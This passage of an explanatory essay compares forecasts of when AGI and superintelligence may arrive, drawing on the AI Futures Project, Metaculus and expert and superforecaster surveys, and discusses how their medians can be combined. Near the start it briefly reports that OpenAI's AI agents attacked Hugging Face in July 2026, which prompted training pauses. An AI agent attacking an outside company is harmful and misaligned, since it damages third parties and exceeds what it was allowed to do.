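The August figures assume that AI development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", with no government intervention to slow it down. The authors' earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some authors had assumed there would be none. Medians from before August may therefore differ partly because the forecasters were answering different questions.

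By then, development was already slower than it could have been. After its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

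A two-week pause has little direct effect on these forecasts. With a four-month doubling time, two weeks is about a ninth of a doubling. The forecasts also concern whichever company is ahead, so if OpenAI stops and a rival continues, the date moves only by the size of OpenAI's lead. An open-ended pause by every leading company would have a much larger effect.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project were proposing to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In their published scenario, the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At a New York City Council hearing in October, Kokotajlo also called for slower development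 of the most advanced models, according to RTTNews' *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026).

His short timelines are consistent with this proposal because his forecast assumes that nobody slows down, and he is trying to bring about a slowdown.

A possible slowdown would lower Halstead's 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If he would give 35 percent for January 2028, a two-year halt beginning before then would lower the January 2030 figure to 35 percent, because later progress would come two years late. If the chance of such a halt is 30 percent, the overall probability of an automated coder by January 2030 is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.525.

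A pause on training that let companies keep building data centres might delay superintelligence by less than it delays the automated coder. Kokotajlo has suggested that if the automated coder comes late, progress afterwards could be extremely fast, because companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power.

The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. If governments restrict development and no automated coder exists by 2030, the forecasters can reasonably say their condition wasn't met. Critics would then have to argue about what would have happened without the restrictions.

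### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists past median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, with AGI now defined as top-expert-dominating AI. The table's April 2026 row applies the shift of a year and a half.

| Forecast as of | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
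| End of 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and are now about four years apart, mostly because Lifland moved towards Kokotajlo. In 2022 Lifland wrote that he and "the crowd" had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two standard tests for language models. He had also been discounting short timelines because he thought people who worked on AI safety were biased towards them.

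Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed a prediction of AGI in 2027. They exaggerated the change by comparing 2027, which had been his most likely year, with a new median. The two can differ by years within a single forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 8 percent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the total doesn't pass 50 percent until then.

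The December 2025 version of the model put full automation of coding about five years later than the version behind *AI 2027*, mostly because of corrections to the model rather than new evidence about AI. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of the speed-up AI provides before coding is fully automated. The earlier version ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and it contained a bug. Lifland had guessed that the earlier version was missing something, so he used a median of 2030 instead of its output of December 2028, a decision he now thinks was right.

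The authors have also graded *AI 2027* against events. In April 2026 they judged that the world was moving about 65 percent as fast as the scenario, and in August they put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent in early 2028. They thought the scenario had been right about coding automation in early 2026 but wrong about China, which had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. These are the authors' own grades, and they depend on which measures the authors include and how they combine them.

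In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026, which has held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that someone who didn't know when he had written it could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history. This impressive record is evidence about his judgement over a few years of gradual progress, but it doesn't test the claim that automated research would soon produce superintelligence.

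### Metaculus

Anyone can publish a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions gave community forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. In 2020, Lifland's median forecast on the site for weakly general AI was 2041. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined estimate from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction-market site, of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2030. That estimate mixes several questions, so it doesn't show whether the community has since become more or less optimistic.

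The Metaculus date of October 2032 falls between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for top-expert-dominating AI. The comparison is loose because the definitions differ and Metaculus forecasters have to allow for wars, bans and pauses. If they assumed that nobody would slow development, their date would presumably be earlier and closer to Kokotajlo's.

Neither Metaculus question requires superintelligence. If any superintelligence would also count as general AI, the community's forecast implies at most a 50% chance of superintelligence by October 2032.

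## What expert surveys say, and how the published bounds compare

Since the 1970s, researchers have also polled people who work on AI. Most of their questions concern human-level AI, but two sets of surveys also covered the chance that superintelligence would follow. A reader can multiply the two probabilities and compare the product with Nielsen's range.

### Researchers who answered "never"

In 2006 AI researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking fifty years of the field. The organisers asked participants to vote on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "never", 50 chose more than 50 years, and 23 expected it sooner. The organisers didn't publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained some of them and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

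Part of the 41 percent vote for "never" probably comes from the question's wording rather than from doubt about human-level AI. "Every other aspect of human intelligence" could include emotion or consciousness, which a machine might not need in order to do most jobs. Attendees at the same conference also voted on when people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought. Only 21 percent chose "never" when the question was about the brain's basic operations, and 14 percent when it was about its architecture. The votes also didn't record confidence, so someone 60 percent sure that it would never happen had to press the same button as someone who was certain.

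In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked directly about superintelligence, using Bostrom's 1998 definition, in a poll of Fellows of the AAAI, a scientific society that gives the title to leading AI researchers. Of the 80 who answered, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it in more than 25 years, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5 percent considered it beyond the foreseeable horizon.

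The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the danger Bostrom described didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. The poll's answer options also make it hard to estimate a probability over a century. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2500 both had to choose "more than 25 years", so the share who expected it by 2100 could be anywhere from 8 to 75 percent.

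### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked for probabilities instead. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They also estimated the chance that, once HLMI existed, a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 2 years and within 30 years.

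The table gives each group's median answers.

| Group | Replies | HLMI 50% likely | HLMI 90% likely | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
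| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median year for a 10 percent chance of HLMI was 2022.

The dates by which the four groups gave HLMI a 50 percent chance are within ten years of each other. The groups disagreed much more about whether superintelligence would follow, with a median of 50 percent among the most-cited authors and 90 percent among people from the AGI conferences. The AGI group supplied 42 percent of the replies, which pulled the overall median up to 75 percent, although no other group's median exceeded 60. For AI experts in general, 50 to 60 percent is a better summary than 75.

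### Multiplying the medians

Across all respondents, the median estimates were a 90 percent chance of HLMI by 2075 and a 75 percent chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. Multiplying them gives 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, or about 68 percent by 2105. The same calculation gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or 45 percent by 2100, for the most-cited authors, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or 81 percent by 2095, for the AGI group.

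Nielsen put the probability of rapid self-improvement to superintelligence by 2111, his event B, between 1 and 81 percent. The figure for the most-cited authors is near the middle of this range, and the AGI group's equals the upper bound. But the survey's event is easier to satisfy than B because it doesn't require the machine to improve itself. It is also easier to satisfy than Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains and not just most professions.

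These products are rough because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual products. Suppose three researchers' probabilities for HLMI are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and their probabilities for superintelligence after HLMI are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. Both medians are 0.5, and their product is 0.25. But the researchers' own products are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, which have a median of 0.09. An analyst could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median, which is possible because Müller and Bostrom put their anonymous data online.

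They also left out people who ticked a "never" box instead of naming a year, as 28 of the 170 respondents did for the 90 percent date. If those answers count as later than every named year, the median for the whole group falls about three fifths of the way through the named years instead of halfway, so it is probably later than 2075.

A researcher could tick "never" for the 90 percent date without thinking HLMI was impossible, for example if they expected its probability to level off at 80 percent. Only seven people ticked "never" for the 50 percent date and two for the 10 percent date, so almost everyone who replied thought HLMI would eventually have at least a 10 percent chance of existing. This result was very different from the vote at Dartmouth.

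The products assume no major disruption, so they are too high as unconditional estimates. A 10 percent chance of a disruption that prevents superintelligence for the rest of the period would lower 68 percent to 61 and 45 percent to about 40. Using the mean answer for the second step (62 percent) instead of the median (75 percent) would also lower the figure for all respondents, from 68 to 56 percent.

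The calculation also errs in the opposite direction by counting superintelligence only if it follows HLMI within 30 years, even when HLMI arrives early. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and arrival that year would leave 65 years before 2105.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It uses a stricter definition of HLMI, under which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks some respondents when HLMI will arrive and others when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table shows when each event reaches a 50 percent chance in the respondents' forecasts.

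| Year of survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the latest survey results. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect anything they learned from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

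The 56-year gap between the last two dates is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could take over every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though definitions and wording may explain part of it. Perhaps people think of surgeons and plumbers when they read "occupation", and of something a computer could do when they read "task".

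AI Impacts usually gives the earlier date more prominence. Its summary, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), acknowledged that omitting the answers about occupations biased the HLMI forecast. Wording has affected the answers to other questions less. In 2023 AI Impacts asked in four ways about the probability of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other.

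The headline years also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose three researchers give HLMI probabilities of 99, 90 and 0 percent by 2100. Their median is 90 percent but their average is 63 percent, because one firm sceptic lowers the average much more than the median.

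Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which HLMI reaches a given probability and others for the probability of HLMI by a given year. People given a year tend to forecast later dates for HLMI.

### Questions about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts has also asked about what would follow HLMI. One question presents the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, slightly more than half of the 299 respondents to this question gave the argument at least an "about even chance" of being broadly correct. Eth and Davidson's estimate for a software intelligence explosion was also close to even.

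Two further questions concern the 2 years and the 30 years after HLMI. In 2022 the median respondent thought there was an 80 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within 30 years of HLMI. The median probability that machines would become "vastly better than humans at all professions" in that time was 60 percent. Combined with the 2022 date for HLMI, this gives a 30 percent chance (0.5 × 0.6) of superintelligence by 2089. Assuming that the 60 percent hasn't changed, the chance reaches 30 percent by 2072 with the 2024 date for HLMI, and by 2128 with the 2024 date for occupations.

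The 60 percent is surprisingly close to the answers of three of Müller and Bostrom's groups, given the different definitions. Machines that beat human workers at every task are closer to superintelligence than machines that match a typical person at most professions. AI Impacts' respondents should therefore have been clearly more optimistic about the second step, unless they were imagining a slower advance or didn't think much about where the first step ended.

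### Superforecasters and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to improve on ordinary surveys by recruiting superforecasters as well as experts. In its 2022 tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months estimating the probability of catastrophic risks and related events. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for good ones.

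One XPT question was whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the superforecasters' median probabilities were 1 percent by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and about 75 percent by 2100. The experts' were 3, 45.5 and 85 percent. Only five of the experts who answered specialised in AI, and their figures for 2050 and 2100 were almost the same as the other experts'.

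Another question defined "advanced AI" as a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer difficult questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the experts' was 2046.

After the tournament, FRI asked for the probability of AGI by 2070, now defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much. The superforecasters' median fell to 13 percent, even though many of them had given Bostrom's affirmation a higher probability by 2050. About 26 percent of them put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50 percent or more, but when asked a simpler question, 38 percent agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years.

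The answers about economic growth were contradictory. The superforecasters' median probability that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year was 3.8 percent by 2070 but only 3 percent by 2100. The experts' medians were 16 and 10 percent. Any such year before 2070 also falls before 2100, so if everyone had answered consistently, the median for 2100 would have been at least as high. Even careful forecasters can contradict themselves about distant events, although this last set of questions carried no prizes.

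The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a continuing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's 2026 forecasts for AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median arrival year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Unlike in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters did not expect AGI later than the experts did.

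Forecasts about what panellists will agree on are easy to misread. In an earlier round, the average expert predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose a scenario of "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as though it were a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two are different because someone certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" and 77 percent something slower would give a majority for "rapid" no chance.

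Few surveys since Etzioni's have asked directly when superintelligence will arrive. The news site Cybernews did so in October 2026, in an online poll of 103 researchers reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It described superintelligence as a system much better than the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. About 6 percent of the researchers thought it already existed, 21 percent expected it in six to ten years, and 13 percent thought it might take more than 25 years.

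Of the poll's respondents, 22 percent thought AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five years. Only 4 percent thought it was impossible, though 52 percent thought it would need a fundamental breakthrough. These are shares of people, so they can't be read directly as probabilities. The sample is also small. AGI in this poll meant a system at the level of a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, a much easier standard to meet than the ones AI Impacts and FRI use.

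### Who replies

For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found researchers. People at these companies tend to expect faster progress than other experts, so including more of them would probably make the survey's predicted dates earlier.

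People who take superintelligence seriously may be more willing to answer a survey about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's because he considered it biased and a waste of time. To find out whether other sceptics had also refused, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied. Three then did. Two of them were from the group of most-cited authors, and both expected HLMI earlier than that group's median. Three replies are too few to settle the question, and the most determined sceptics would presumably still have refused.

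In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered how large such an effect could be. About 40 percent of respondents to the 2023 survey had given at least a 10 percent chance to extinction or something similarly bad. He estimated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 20 percent. (The exact figure is 18 percent. If 18 of every 100 researchers were worried and replied at three times the rate of the other 82, they would account for 54 of every 136 replies, or 40 percent.) A bias of this size would matter, but a large minority of researchers would still be worried.

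A self-selected audience can differ far more than that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of people who came to a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection accounts for only part of the difference, because the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and ran the poll more than two years later.

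*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers. Asked an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent mentioned existential risk, according to Portfolio. By contrast, 51 percent of respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. A researcher can hold both views, since misinformation or unemployment may seem more pressing than a catastrophe with a one-in-ten chance. How often researchers bring up superintelligence is therefore a poor guide to the probability they would give it.

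### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting when it will improve. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. The most popular answer, more than 50 years, was right, but others wrongly chose 20 years. Müller and Bostrom mention research showing that people tend to predict human-level AI about 25 years ahead, regardless of when they make the prediction. If so, a date in the 2040s from a survey in the 2020s may partly reflect this tendency.

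More recent errors have mostly been in the other direction, with progress coming sooner than forecast. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the AI experts' was 2030. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several systems have since solved Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, the first in 2025. Across the Olympiad question and three questions about standard AI tests, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and the AI experts 24.6 percent.

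The experts on the newer panel may be making the same mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The AI Impacts surveys also suggest underestimation, because each date for HLMI is earlier than the one before. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row towards earlier dates would happen one time in eight, so the revisions are only a mild sign of bias. Part of the movement may also come from changes in who replied.

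Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Those with later timelines were slightly more accurate, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This single year of forecasts therefore doesn't show that people with the shortest timelines understand AI best. People can evidently agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI, because they differ over what the scores will lead to.

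The surveys are difficult to correct for past errors. Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass certain tests, which is a good reason to move the dates for human-level AI earlier. It is weaker evidence about the step to superintelligence, because no forecast of that step can be checked yet. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of expert forecast and found that every group had shortened its timelines, but that none seemed especially reliable.

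### The surveys beside the other estimates

The next table multiplies each survey's probability for human-level AI by the chance that superintelligence follows within 30 years. FRI's figures and the 2024 AI Impacts results don't include a usable estimate of that chance, so those rows use the 60 percent from AI Impacts' 2022 survey.

| Survey | Human-level AI | Superintelligence within 30 years of it | Product |
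|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 50% by 2040 | 75% | 38% by 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 50% by 2050 | 50% | 25% by 2080 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 50% by 2059 | 60% | 30% by 2089 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 50% by 2042 | 60% (borrowed) | 30% by 2072 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2022 | 20.5% by 2050 | 60% (borrowed) | 12% by 2080 |
| FRI experts, 2022 | 45.5% by 2050 | 60% (borrowed) | 27% by 2080 |
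| FRI experts, 2026 | 40% by 2050 | 60% (borrowed) | 24% by 2080 |

The products look more consistent than they are. Four rows start from the year in which the probability of human-level AI reaches 50 percent, and multiplying that by a second step of 50 to 75 percent always gives between 25 and 38 percent. The useful information in those rows is therefore the dates. The definitions of human-level AI also vary, and the problems with multiplying medians affect every row.

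The figures are higher over a longer period. The 2026 panel's 80 percent by 2100 gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, or 48 percent by 2130, close to the 45 percent by 2100 from the most-cited authors a decade earlier. Both fall within Nielsen's moderate range for B of 4 to 64 percent, and every survey's product is well above his minimum of 1 percent. Davidson's method, which does not account for how capable AI systems have become, gave AGI a 20 percent chance by 2100, a quarter of the panel's 80 percent.

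The medians agree with Nielsen's range, but individual experts' answers can fall outside it. He thought a reasonable person would give the second step at most 90 percent. At least half of the AGI conference group gave 90 percent or more for superintelligence within 30 years. Among all 170 respondents, the average answer to that question was 62 percent, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so an expert chosen at random could easily be 30 or 40 points from the average.

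The AI Impacts survey differs most strikingly from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave transformative AGI a 0.4 percent chance by 2043, while the survey's respondents gave HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2042. The two definitions are quite similar, since both require machines that are cheaper than human workers at nearly everything. The forecasts differ partly because AI Impacts asks only whether machines could do the work and excludes major disruption, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also required enough robots and chips and allowed for wars and regulation. But removing their five steps for disruption raises their estimate only to 1.1 percent. The survey's result for its question about occupations, 50 percent by 2098, is much closer to their estimate of 41 percent by 2100.

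The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect superintelligence much earlier than the surveyed researchers do. Lifland's figures imply at least a 30 percent chance by mid-2033 if nobody slows development, while the latest AI Impacts survey doesn't reach 30 percent until 2072. The surveys exaggerate this gap because their questions covered only two periods, 2 years and 30 years after HLMI. A researcher who expected superintelligence five years after HLMI could express that only in the 30-year answer. If the full 60 percent probability for 30 years applied within five years instead, the survey's figure would reach 30 percent by 2047, about 14 years after Lifland's date.
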